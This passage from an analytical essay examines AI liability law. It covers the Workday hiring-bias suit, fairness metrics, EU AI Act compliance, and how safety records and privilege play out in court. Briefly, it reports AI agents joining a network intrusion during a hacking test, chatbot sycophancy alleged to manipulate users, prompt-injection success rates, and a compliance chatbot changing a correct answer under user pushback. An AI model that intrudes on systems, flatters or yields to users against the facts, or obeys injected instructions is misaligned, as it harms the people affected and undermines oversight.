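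State governments have chosen an easier route. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about its products. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI built its models to manipulate users and make them dependent. Iowa has added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, the issue raised by the Hugging Face intrusion.

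A state that sues OpenAI over deceptive marketing has to show that what the company told the public did not match what its products did, but it does not usually have to prove that a chatbot caused anyone's death. A failure rate across thousands of test conversations may therefore be better evidence than any single transcript, and a state's lawyers would want to compare figures such as the drop from 100% to 73.5% with OpenAI's advertising.

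## Hiring software: discrimination law and fairness metrics

Discrimination lawyers have used statistics about large groups for fifty years, although such statistics reveal little about the cause of one person's death. Few AI cases in the federal courts concern discrimination, and the best known is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, a maker of human resources software, and none has hired him. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, alleging that Workday's AI recommendation system discriminates by race, age and disability.

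One of the tools in dispute, Candidate Skills Match, picks out the skills in a job posting and an application and gives the employer a rating from "strong" to "low". Each employer decides whether to switch it on, so Workday describes itself as a vendor that made none of the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. But Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that she let Mobley argue that the software had discriminatory effects and that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because its customers had allegedly handed over part of the work of rejecting people. She reasoned that if the software had merely applied criteria the employer chose, Workday would have been no more liable than the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age.

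### The age collective

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age claim. People must opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action usually covers everyone with the claim unless they opt out. To join this one, a person must be 40 or over and have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must also have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person, and either the employer must have received that result or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically.

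Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, so the notice could lead to hundreds of millions of claims. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Plaintiffs have to show little more than a plausible claim at this stage, so passing it does not establish whether the software discriminates.

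More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. In March 2026, according to HR Dive, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. In June she let claims under California law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its hiring tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this state law makes Workday responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

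On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse class status for the other claims. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

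The last point is a poor substitute for a controlled experiment. People who join a suit over rejections have mostly been rejected everywhere, so their experiences would look alike whether or not the software did anything. A researcher would want to compare how often an employer advanced older and younger applicants before and after it turned on the feature, which also requires knowing applicants' ages.

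### Treatment, impact and four fifths

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which an employer rejects someone because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice shuts out one group much more than another, whether or not the employer intended it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company had required diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, in 1991.

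According to Lin's order, a plaintiff claiming disparate impact must show a significant disparity affecting a protected group, identify the specific practice at issue, and show a causal link between them. Unlike a disparate treatment claim, this does not require plaintiffs to show that they were qualified. Workday wanted to exclude unqualified applicants from the collective, but Lin refused because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, not losing a particular job. Qualifications can still matter when applicants seek damages.

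Even if an applicant proves a disparity, the employer can defend the practice under Title VII by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can then point to an equally useful practice that would exclude fewer people. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the employer needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

The best-known measure of disparity is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in guidelines issued in 1978. An investigator divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group, and a result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Agencies use it as a rule of thumb for enforcement, and courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. The guidelines apply the rule to race, sex and ethnic groups, so it does not formally govern the age claim, the only one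 Lin has certified so far.

On 23 April 2025 President Trump directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley in court, citing its own guidance on measuring the adverse impact of AI hiring tools, but it later deleted that guidance. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the commission would close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact.

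An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Mobley's claims continue. But an applicant rejected by software rarely knows how it treated anyone else, and an agency could demand that information without a class of plaintiffs. Without the agencies, enforcement depends on private suits and the states, so the June ruling on California law matters more than a procedural decision usually does.

### One tool, four metrics

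Fairness researchers also measure disparity, in more than one way. Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 are qualified. In both groups, it accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified. It therefore accepts 50 people from group A (40 qualified and 10 unqualified) and 38 from group B (24 qualified and 14 unqualified).

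| Metric | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants accepted | 50% | 38% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants accepted | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Shares of qualified and of unqualified applicants accepted | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Share of accepted applicants who are qualified | 80% | 63% | No |

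An engineer who had chosen equalised odds, often described as equal error rates, would report the tool as fair. An investigator would divide 38 by 50 and count the result, 0.76, as evidence of adverse impact.

The conflict comes from arithmetic and not from a bug. If *q* is the share of a group that is qualified, the tool's selection rate is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

Any difference in *q* therefore becomes a difference in selection rates. A tool that accepted every qualified person and nobody else would take 50 from group A and 30 from group B, for a ratio of 0.6. Improving the tool's accuracy lowers the ratio, while a tool that chose at random would be expected to pass. When *q* differs between groups, a tool with equal error rates also cannot have predictive parity unless it accepts no unqualified people.

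The legal answer also depends on sample size. With 100 people in each group, a gap of 12 points is about 1.7 standard deviations, and courts often look for at least two. With 1,000 in each group, the same percentages give 5.4. The ratio of selection rates is 0.76 in both cases, so a small employer and a large one could face very different lawsuits over the same tool.

### Whose mistake is the mismatch?

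Alice Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji argued in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) that machine learning researchers borrow terms from American discrimination law and change their meaning. Fairness papers often use "disparate impact" to mean a failed four-fifths test, but lawyers treat a failed test as only the first step in a disparate impact case. On this view, the tool with a ratio of 0.76 has not yet broken the law, but its owner has to justify it. Equal error rates would be useful evidence for that, since they suggest that equally qualified people had equal chances.

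A developer can fairly reply that this is little help at the design stage. The developer cannot write "a judge will accept our justification" into a specification, but "keep the ratio above 0.8" is easy to write and test. In the example, two more acceptances from group B would be enough to reach 0.8. The obvious way to get them is to lower the cut-off score for group B, but Title VII has prohibited different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests since 1991. A lawful remedy usually has to change the tool for everybody, for instance by dropping a criterion that excludes many members of group B and predicts little about their work.

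In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell found that courts applying European Union law have no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a disparity is too large, often without detailed statistics. Wachter and colleagues concluded that developers cannot code this judgment into a system, but proposed a measure that developers and judges could both use as a starting point, called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, first overall and then among people who are alike in some legitimate respect.

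In the example, group B makes up half the applicants, but 55% of those rejected and 43% of those accepted. This disparity disappears when we look at qualified and unqualified applicants separately. Among the qualified, for instance, group B makes up 6 of the 16 rejected and 24 of the 64 accepted, which is 37.5% of each. Whether this explains the disparity depends on whether "qualified" is a legitimate basis for comparison, which is a legal question about how qualification was measured.

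In a second paper, *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), the same three directly criticised fairness metrics that require equal error rates. These metrics treat the existing labels as correct, so a tool can satisfy them by reproducing any bias in the labels. In the example, suppose that 50 people in group B could do the job, but the label, copied from past hiring decisions, marks only 30 of them as qualified. The tool accepts 24 of those 30 and 4 of the other 20, whom it treats as unqualified. It has then accepted 28 of the 50 capable people in group B, or 56%, against 80% in group A, but the fairness report still shows 80% for both.

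Defenders of error rates rightly reply that demographic parity ignores qualifications. If *q* reflects something like a nursing licence, an employer cannot lawfully hire unlicensed applicants and has no reason to apologise for the resulting gap between groups. Equal error rates are strong evidence of fairness when the label is a licence, but almost worthless when it is resemblance to the company's current employees. Mobley alleges something close to the second case, claiming that one Workday product learns from a customer's current staff and so favours applicants like them. Workday says that product only connects employers to other companies' AI.

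### The same tool under the EU AI Act

A company that sold the example tool in Europe would have to describe and justify it before anyone complained. The AI Act lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Articles 9 to 15 require the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, to manage risks, govern its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, give instructions to the employer, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Annex IV sets out what the documentation must contain. For recruitment tools, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body.

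These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and similar uses. A tool already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt to turn the duties into engineering tasks. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, researchers from Italian universities and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo studied a system in which a third-party language model reads CVs and job descriptions, scores the candidates and draws up a shortlist, while a recruiter makes the final decision. They broke Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and 488 questions.

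Several of the questions would expose the example tool's weak points. Article 9 requires the provider to name known risks to fundamental rights, and Punzi and colleagues suggest comparing outputs across demographic groups as evidence, which would reveal the 50 and the 38. Article 10 requires the provider to explain which features of a CV it assumes will predict job performance and how it chose the labels for testing. The dispute over "qualified" is about those choices. A question on Annex IV covers what the score is meant to measure and whether the provider can see the whole calculation. Other questions cover which patterns in the logs would count as a warning, what a recruiter needs to overrule a score, and what happens if the supplier changes the underlying model.

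The Act does not set a pass mark for any of this. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) observe in *MARLA*, a proposal for how regulators and firms could learn from each other under the Act, that there is no consensus on what level of bias, robustness or accuracy amounts to compliance. An engineer asked to assess robustness looks for a benchmark and a number, while a lawyer reading the same article thinks about obligations and the state of the art, and neither can easily check the other's answer. The provider of the example tool could report equalised odds, justify that choice of metric, and have respectable documentation for a tool that fails the American rule of thumb.

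A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model may be unable to answer some of the 488 questions. If the Commission's AI Office asks, the model's maker must give it a detailed account of how the model was trained, but it owes companies that build on the model only a less detailed summary, and trade secrets can limit what else it shares. Yet the company that sells the recruitment tool is legally responsible for the whole system. Punzi and colleagues rely partly on contracts to fill the gap, as commercial lawyers would, but a software firm buying from one of the largest AI developers has little power to insist on disclosure. The toolkit still needs testing in practice, and a bank's compliance department is better equipped to use it than most suppliers of recruitment software.

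### Who does the translating

Somebody first has to recognise that the system is high-risk. In *Self-Service or Not*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff a web questionnaire that returns a risk category under the Act. They watched 11 of them each classify one of their own systems and logged how the other 67 used the tool alone.

Participants struggled with legal terms such as "safety component" and with what counts as an "AI system". On the question about prohibited practices, several of the 11 thought like safety researchers and considered how somebody might misuse their system. The question concerned its intended use, so they misclassified it. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with at least one question, and nine of them named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment. Only six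 clicked for an expert's contact details, although users rated having an expert available as the most helpful form of support. Clicks and ratings are better evidence of hesitation than of error, and all the participants came from one employer. Recruitment tools should be among the easier systems to classify, since the Act names that use.

The work that follows classification is harder, and there is less evidence about it. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues interviewed ten experts for *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), then surveyed 15 people who work on requirements, data science, project management and related tasks in AI projects. Fourteen of the 15 thought the Act was at least rather important, and one worked for an organisation that had fully implemented the Act's requirements. Six relied on checklists, tables or wikis that people review by hand, and none had automated the collection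 of evidence.

Twelve of the 15 respondents named legal and liability risk as a main worry about breaking the rules, far more than named operational disruption or data incidents. So people on the technical side think about compliance in terms of liability, at least in this small group, which the researchers recruited through their own networks. Seven respondents also said that their data did not cover subgroups well. This may matter more to applicants, because nobody can reliably calculate any of the four metrics without that coverage.

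Smaller firms may turn to free online compliance checkers. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) started with 45 checkers and studied 12. They ran six invented cases, including a provider of CV-screening software, through the eight that use questionnaires and collected 48 reports.

Ten of the 12 checkers covered the articles on prohibited practices and high-risk classification. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which involve most of the recruitment provider's work. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may", compared with roughly 13% to 23% in the text collections researchers use to study hedging, though legal advice ought to hedge more than a biology paper. Verbs such as "must" and "should" appeared mostly in statements of duty and seldom in instructions that someone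 could follow. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer was correct, but a checker that gives way to objections may also give way when the user is wrong. Tao and colleagues did not determine the correct legal answer for every report, so their figures measure coverage and clarity more than accuracy.

All three studies suggest that lawyers, or tools that imitate them, can say which articles apply and engineers can run tests, but few people are deciding what test result would satisfy an article. Whether the example tool passes depends on that decision.

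### A complete file and a failing ratio

A good technical file holds facts that no fairness metric can recover. It records where the CVs and labels came from, so a reader could see that "qualified" meant "hired in the past". It records the intended purpose, so an investigator can tell whether an employer used a tool built for sales staff to screen nurses. It also describes what the recruiter sees and can change. In Mobley's case, the effect of a score would depend on whether recruiters ignored it or read only the applications marked "strong", which is one reason Workday argues that a court would have to examine its role job by job. American law firms recommend a private version of this record. Fisher Phillips, for example, tells employers to audit their vendors and ask for documentation.

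But a provider could answer all 488 questions honestly and still sell a tool that accepts 50 people from one group and 38 from the other. The file can show that recruiters have the power to overrule the score without showing that any of them ever do. It can also show that the provider removed age and race from the data, but under the plaintiffs' theory, as Maynard Nexsen describes it, years of experience can stand in for age and an employment gap for illness. Only a comparison of outcomes reveals the resulting disparity, and it works even when nobody can explain how the model reached its scores.

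The comparison requires data on who belongs to which group, which employers often avoid collecting, partly on legal advice. The AI Act makes a narrow exception to Europe's data protection rules that lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. In California, Lin suggested using graduation dates to estimate who was over forty when deciding whom to notify. Unless the plaintiffs find a similar way to estimate age, the trial over whether the software disadvantages older people will begin without anyone having calculated the ratio.

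## Safety records: a defence in court and evidence against the company

An employer that calculated the ratio for its hiring software and got 0.76 would have a record that could help either side in court. If the employer then dropped the criterion that caused the gap, the record would show that it had looked for a problem and dealt with it. If it kept using the tool unchanged, an applicant's lawyer could use the record to prove that it knew about the gap.

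Most written risk assessments can both help and hurt a company in court. Whether the company took reasonable care depends partly on what it did before the harm, and a dated assessment is good evidence of that. But whether the harm was foreseeable depends on what the company knew or should have known, and the same assessment shows that it had thought of the risk.

### What lawyers tell companies to write down

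In August 2026, Cohen and other Ballard Spahr lawyers wrote about the Hugging Face intrusion and recommended that a company planning a test with weaker safeguards record its risk assessment, the containment it is relying on, and who approved the decision. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a known risk, so a company can answer the charge by showing its reasoning. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* also recommends documenting risk controls, because jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable.

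Other corporate lawyers teach employees to write less. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, describes this training as routine. It cites a guide called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, which warns that writing "this is negligence", even in notes, can give the other side damaging evidence. The guide also gives some sensible advice that a safety researcher would share, such as labelling a statement as opinion when it goes beyond what the writer knows.

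In their October column for Axios, VandeHei and Allen argue that candour makes AI safer but lawsuits harder to defend. Every honest warning is also evidence that the company foresaw the harm, so they expect general counsels, the companies' senior lawyers, to press for fewer warnings. They give no example of a general counsel who has done so, but plaintiffs have already used companies' candour against them. Judge Conway let Megan Garcia's suit proceed partly because of Google's own alleged safety concerns, and the Raines took the drop from 100% to 73.5% from an OpenAI system card. VandeHei and Allen add that the companies will likely reply that they spoke about the dangers often and worked to reduce them.

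Whether a safety record helps or hurts a company depends largely on what the company does next, so Ballard Spahr's advice and the Axios argument conflict less than they seem to. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced an alarm to a hacking test and advised that the run did not need to stop. Written reasons for that advice would help OpenAI now if they addressed the agents' route to the internet, but would hurt it if they mentioned only the schedule.

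### Discovery and privilege

In an American civil suit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial, including emails, chat messages, drafts and test logs. Lawyers call this discovery. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting anything relevant.

The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. It covers the communication but not the facts in it. A company that emails its test results to a lawyer can withhold the email, but sending the results does not make them secret.

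In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the authors who are suing wanted to know why the company had deleted two training datasets, Books1 and Books2. In a 2025 email quoted in Stein (2026), OpenAI's lawyers told them that it had no "non-privileged reasons" for the deletion. According to JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved*, Judge Ona Wang found that OpenAI had waived its privilege, partly because it had already given "non-use" as a reason and partly because it had put its good faith at issue by denying wilful infringement. Judge Sidney Stein overruled that decision in February 2026. The authors can therefore prove that OpenAI deleted the data, but they may never read what its lawyers wrote about the reasons.

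### The price of knowing

In California, a jury can award punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the claimant, only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must connect that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent, so a warning in a slide deck for executives is far more damaging to the company than the same warning in an engineer's log.

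In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a California appeals court heard the case of a boy severely burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was weak, and the company knew of cheap ways to fix it. The trial judge cut the jury's award of $125 million in punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced sum. If Ford had acted on the tests, they would have been excellent evidence of care.

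This can affect whether a company runs a test at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a product has a 10% chance of causing $10 million in harm, and that a court would hold the company liable 40% of the time if no test had revealed the flaw. The expected legal cost is 0.1 × 0.4 × $10 million, or $400,000. If the company tests the product, finds the flaw and spends $200,000 on a fix that cuts the chance of harm to 2% and the chance of liability to 20%, the expected legal cost falls to $40,000, for a total of $240,000. But if it finds the flaw and releases the product without the fix, the chance of liability might rise to 80%, with $20 million in punitive damages on top, for an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.8 × $30 million, or $2.4 million.

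With these figures, running the test is cheaper for the company only if it is at least 93% sure that it will act on a bad result. Under Hand's formula, the company should clearly make the fix, which costs $200,000 and reduces the expected harm by $800,000. But a lawyer who looked only at the client's exposure, and doubted that the client would delay a launch, could still advise against the test. The law partly removes this advantage of not testing by holding companies to what they *should* have known, but a claimant then has to prove what the test would have found.

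### What researchers want the records for

Safety researchers keep many of the same records so that other people can check and repeat their work. Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and their logs let another team try the same attack on a newer model or notice that the original success was a fluke. Because OpenAI had kept the transcripts, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could work out why agents had joined it. Anthropic found its own three incidents by searching old test runs. Many companies delete old messages on a schedule, partly to limit what they would have to hand over in a lawsuit. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, its search in July would have missed the run in April.

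Researchers also need negative results, meaning findings that something does not work. Suppose 20 teams test a useless safeguard, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. On average one team will be wrong, and if only that team publishes, other developers may adopt the safeguard. Publishing the other 19 results would correct the mistake, but a plaintiff could use any of them to show that the company that produced it knew the safeguard was useless.

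Records that satisfy a researcher may not satisfy a lawyer. For prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports success rates, including 57.1% for a model operating a computer with added safeguards. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, contains no such rates. It recommends that organisations evaluate and document security, assign responsibility, decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each major risk, and document the remaining risk for customers and users. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends testing for prompt injection, but each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate.

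The system card is more useful to a researcher, who can repeat the test on the next model to see whether the 57.1% figure falls. A litigator would want the information described in the framework, such as who accepted the remaining risk and why. Neither document is a good substitute for the other, and a company could follow the framework by filling in a register from which a researcher would learn almost nothing. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has the same limitation, because auditors certify a company's management process and not the safety of its models. Anthropic has held the certificate since January 2025, and could hold it even if its model resisted very few attacks.

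### Meta's lawyers and Meta's researchers

In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees accused the company of suppressing research on children who used its virtual reality (VR) products. *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025), a statement from their representatives at Whistleblower Aid, alleges that Meta deleted or doctored findings about grooming, sexual harassment and violence. *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports that employees also accuse Meta of using lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive studies. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office cites the whistleblowers' exhibits, including guidance telling researchers not to ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. Meta's spokesperson, Dani Lever, called the whistleblowers'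 examples cherry-picked (techyes, *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*).

A court ruling six weeks later concerned other research, though it seemed to confirm the story. The District of Columbia had sued Meta over teenagers' mental health. Meta handed over four sets of messages between its researchers, then claimed them back as privileged because they repeated advice from its lawyers. Judge Yvonne Williams ruled against Meta on 23 October 2025 in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. She applied the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses the privilege by using a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. In Washington, the exception also covers some other serious misconduct. Williams noted that the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research while Meta was already facing related lawsuits.

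Williams found only probable cause, and added in a footnote that the court was not deciding whether Meta had committed misconduct. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

In January 2026 Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, examined the same four documents and upheld the privilege. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, goes through Kang's reasons document by document. (Spoliation is the destruction or alteration of evidence.)

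| Researchers' messages about | Williams, Washington | Kang, California |
|---|---|---|
| A study proposal (documents 1 and 2) | Lawyers wanted passages on teenagers' vulnerability removed because government investigators could use them | Staff discussed changes but ultimately did not make them, and earlier versions survive |
| The design of the study (document 3) | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers because of lawsuits | The two disputed messages do not mention changing evidence, and earlier versions survive |
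| Slides for Meta's executives (document 4) | Lawyers gave advice on a presentation about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested edits and the slides changed, but earlier versions survive |

Kang ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions and left the plaintiffs free to try again if those versions turned out not to exist. The two judges were also applying different law. Three days after Kang's order, a Los Angeles judge went further. In a ruling that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote, the judge held that privilege protects a lawyer's advice on which research to do, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

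In May, Kang rejected another attempt to use the exception but ordered Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). In July, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals refused to overturn Williams, but this did not mean it agreed with her. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that it could intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion.

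Documents show that lawyers with litigation in mind advised Meta's researchers to change or limit work on harm to teenagers, and that at least one presentation changed. That is serious even without the claims that Meta destroyed evidence or doctored its VR studies, which remain allegations. The judges were mainly deciding whether evidence had survived, while a researcher would worry more about the studies that never took place. Kang could order Meta to produce two versions of a slide deck, but no judge can order it to produce answers to questions that teenagers were never asked. Advice to leave a question out chills research most, and under the Los Angeles ruling it stays confidential.

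### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. Robinson also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. Robinson would have been well placed to see if lawyers were weakening safety research at OpenAI.

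On leaving OpenAI, Robinson argued in an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes too little care (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports Robinson's argument that the company has thrived by trial and error, but that its failures grow with the technology's capabilities. Robinson could not recall a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. In an NPR interview, Robinson called the culture broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson's point is that the problem is not a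 missing rule.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The reply describes plans, so it neither confirms nor refutes Robinson's account of the past. Some evidence does support OpenAI, since according to Constantin it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

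Robinson's resignation and the reasons for it are documented. The claim that OpenAI takes too little care is Robinson's judgment, though Robinson knew the company's safety reports unusually well. Neither the resignation nor the judgment is evidence that lawyers discouraged the research. The case does suggest how commercial pressure makes lawyers more cautious. A company that is always rushing to the next launch is less likely to act on a bad test result, and a written result does the most legal damage when the company has not acted on it.

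### Europe's new product liability rules

American discovery penalises companies that record risks and then do nothing about them. The European Union is about to make withholding records riskier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, imposes strict liability for defective products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it is built into a machine or runs online. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. An older AI system can fall under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it.

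A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to take account of trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The technical file that the AI Act requires can therefore also serve as evidence in a lawsuit.

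A European family in the Raines' position might ask for a chatbot's test results on long conversations. The right to ask would itself be a considerable change in much of Europe, where claimants have never had anything as broad as American discovery. If the developer refused to comply with a court order to disclose the results, the family would no longer have to prove that the chatbot was defective. They would still have to show that the defect caused the death. But if the court accepted that technical complexity made this excessively difficult and that a causal link was likely, it could presume causation as well.

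The directive does not fully solve the problem of studies that never happen, because a developer that never ran the test would have nothing to withhold. It does make ignorance a weaker excuse. A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can remove this defence in some cases. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant, so when one laboratory publishes a failure, the publication weakens the defence for every company whose product has the same flaw.

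The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It would not cover a claim by PocketOS for its database or a discrimination claim like Derek Mobley's. English claimants can't rely on it because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

### When the paperwork becomes the standard

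Even a company that writes everything down may be doing so mainly to impress courts. The best-known theory of how this happens comes from the American sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied employment discrimination law. In her account, legislatures pass laws with vague duties, and employers respond with visible structures such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promote as good practice. Once most employers have these structures, judges start to treat them as evidence that an employer obeyed the law, whether or not they reduce discrimination. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because regulated organisations end up shaping what the law means.

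In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues tested the theory on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to such structures over time. They deferred most when plaintiffs had little power, and when the legal theory required them to rule on features of an organisation that nobody could observe directly. The second condition fits AI companies well, since a judge can easily read a policy but cannot observe whether a model is safe.

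Other research shows that compliance structures can change outcomes. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Making particular people responsible for diversity did much more to bring women and Black people into management than diversity training, which had little effect. For AI, this suggests that records naming who accepted a risk are more useful than general statements of principle.

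Under the common law, a company can also be negligent even if it follows its industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Hand's court held the owners liable. Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

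American judges have had little chance to defer to AI safety paperwork, since Yu and Hutson found no dispute about safety certification in the 559 opinions they studied. The Texas AI statute, in force since January 2026, already gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through red-teaming, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's generative AI supplement or a similar framework. Rewarding companies that look for their own failures is a good way to address the problem of tests that are never run. The defence for following a framework is closer to what Edelman warned about, because a company can follow NIST's guidance without reaching any particular level of safety.

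### Protecting safety research from the courtroom

One proposal to stop the fear of lawsuits from discouraging safety research is a legal privilege that would protect a company's own safety reviews from disclosure in court. An American court recognised a similar privilege in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), protecting the minutes of staff meetings about a patient's death so that doctors could speak frankly. But most federal courts have been reluctant to extend it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, since companies already have good reasons to carry them out. Safety researchers who have read the Meta messages might doubt that those reasons are enough.

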